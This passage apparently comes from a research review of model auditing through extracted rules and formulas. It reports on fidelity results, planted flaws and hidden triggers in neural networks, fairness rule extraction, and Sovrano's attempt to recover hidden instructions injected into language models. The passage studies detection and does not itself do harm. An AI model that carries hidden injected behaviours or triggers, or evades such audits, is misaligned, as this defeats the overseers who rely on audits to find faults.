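| Measure | Astra | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference in log-odds | 0.126 | 0.186 |
| R² | 0.976 | 0.959 |
| Terms in the formula | 128 (median) | 42 |

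For a patient at 50% risk, a difference of 0.126 is about 3 percentage points and 0.186 is about 5. Astra's lead may come partly from using three times as many terms, and a formula with 128 terms is hard to read. Both formulas did worse on the neural networks, with mean differences of 0.269 and 0.302.

The analyst's formula also shows on real data that high fidelity can hide a fault. Apart from two interactions involving age, the formula only adds up separate effects, so it can't express any of the eight planted groups exactly. It still had an R² of at least 0.90 on every model.

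Liu and Yang also tested whether surprising patterns in the clean models held for patients. Of the 601 unexpected relationships that Astra reported, 11% held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A conventional statistical search produced a shorter list, of which 28% held. Among the relationships that passed a check on the training data, 33% of Astra's and 30% of the search's held. An accurate description of a model may therefore mostly describe noise that the model has learned.

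The test covered only one language model and one set of patients, whose published results Astra may have known. The flaws were large, and the instructions named all three kinds. None resembled a fault confined to one hundred-thousandth of the input space, so the 96% success rate is weak evidence about the chance of finding such a fault.

### Does access to the inside help?

Liu and Yang repeated the audit on two clean neural networks, this time giving Astra's code access to the weights. The formulas had a mean R² of 0.951, compared with 0.947 through queries alone. Because these networks had no planted flaws, the comparison doesn't show whether the weights would help find a flaw.

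In their simulated study, which did test that, Astra found the underestimated women farmers in all three runs with the weights and in all three without them. On a network with no such bias, it raised one false alarm in three runs with the weights and none without. The weights showed no sign of helping, though there were only a few runs.

Nusrat and Nusrat tried the opposite arrangement, giving Claude the weights but not letting it run code. It identified 16 of 18 flaws, including one of the three hidden triggers. With queries instead of weights, it found the flaw in all five faulty networks it tested that had no hidden trigger. It again found one trigger, but in a different network. The queries took two to three minutes per network, while reading the weights often took more than ten.

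Access to a model's internals made more difference in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), which examined language models on tasks such as credit scoring. Changing how a model represented gender internally revealed substantial bias in most of the models, while changing explicit gender words in the text often suggested little. Queries using masculine and feminine first names then confirmed the bias in credit scoring. Queries could therefore detect this bias, but the auditors had to think of using names. Auditors have fewer inputs to overlook in a table with 25 columns than in free text.

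### Extracted rules that locate bias

Rules can describe a fault directly if the learner's target is the fault instead of the model's output. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Invariants*, built a tool called Remi on this idea. It works on classifiers:

1. Take a person's record and change a protected attribute such as sex or ethnicity, along with anything that depends on it.
2. Query the model on both versions.
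3. Label the pair unfair if the two decisions differ.
4. Grow a tree that predicts which pairs are unfair, and turn its leaves into rules.

One test used a hiring program that bases its decisions only on college rank and years of experience. In the simulated population, ethnicity affects college rank. Of 30,000 applicants, 2,250 would have received a different decision if their ethnicity, and with it their college rank, had been different.

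An ordinary surrogate tree reproduced the program's decisions with an accuracy of 1.00 after rounding but located none of the 2,250 cases. This is possible because a tree can copy the decisions without mentioning ethnicity. The tree fitted to pairs located about 2,233. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Akash and colleagues ran the method behind the ordinary tree for only one round, and it normally runs for several.

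The rules were less tidy on real models. For 12 neural networks trained on the Adult income data, they covered 41% to 84% of the unfair cases a separate search tool found. Each network needed over 430 rules, averaging 14 to 19 conditions each. A computer can use such a list to send doubtful cases to a person, but the list is too long to read as an overview. Even in the hiring example, where human review reduced the unfair decisions from 2,250 to 2, the rules also flagged 2,670 fair cases.

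The same idea should work for regressors, with the difference between the two outputs as the target. In the original example model, raising x2 by 0.2 adds 6 to the output if x2 starts between 0.3 and 0.5, and otherwise adds nothing. A tree fitted to these differences needs only two cuts to separate the affected inputs from the rest.

Paired queries give strong evidence for each case they flag, because the pair shows the change in output. But *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), which compares two queries for every hiring decision, notes that its audit can't detect influence from a proxy that the auditor hasn't listed. Estimating how common the bias is also requires knowing who uses the system. *P2NIA* (2025) shows that an auditor without that information gets a biased estimate.

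Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, tested rule extraction on numeric outputs. He gave five language models hidden instructions, such as to write longer answers about uncommon topics with a positive image. He then scored each topic on 11 properties, measured features of the answers such as length and readability, and tried to recover 14 planted rules from these numbers.

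Surrogate trees recovered none of the rules exactly. RuleFit, which collects rules from many trees and keeps the most useful, ranked the exact rule first in 31% of cases. Sovrano's own method, RuleSHAP, gives more weight to rules about influential inputs and did so in 57%. Exact recovery is a strict test, because different conditions can pick out the same topics. The two methods' top rules identified the affected topics about equally well, scoring 0.75 and 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. RuleSHAP returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per language model, and an auditor who didn't know what to look for would have to decide how far down the list to read.
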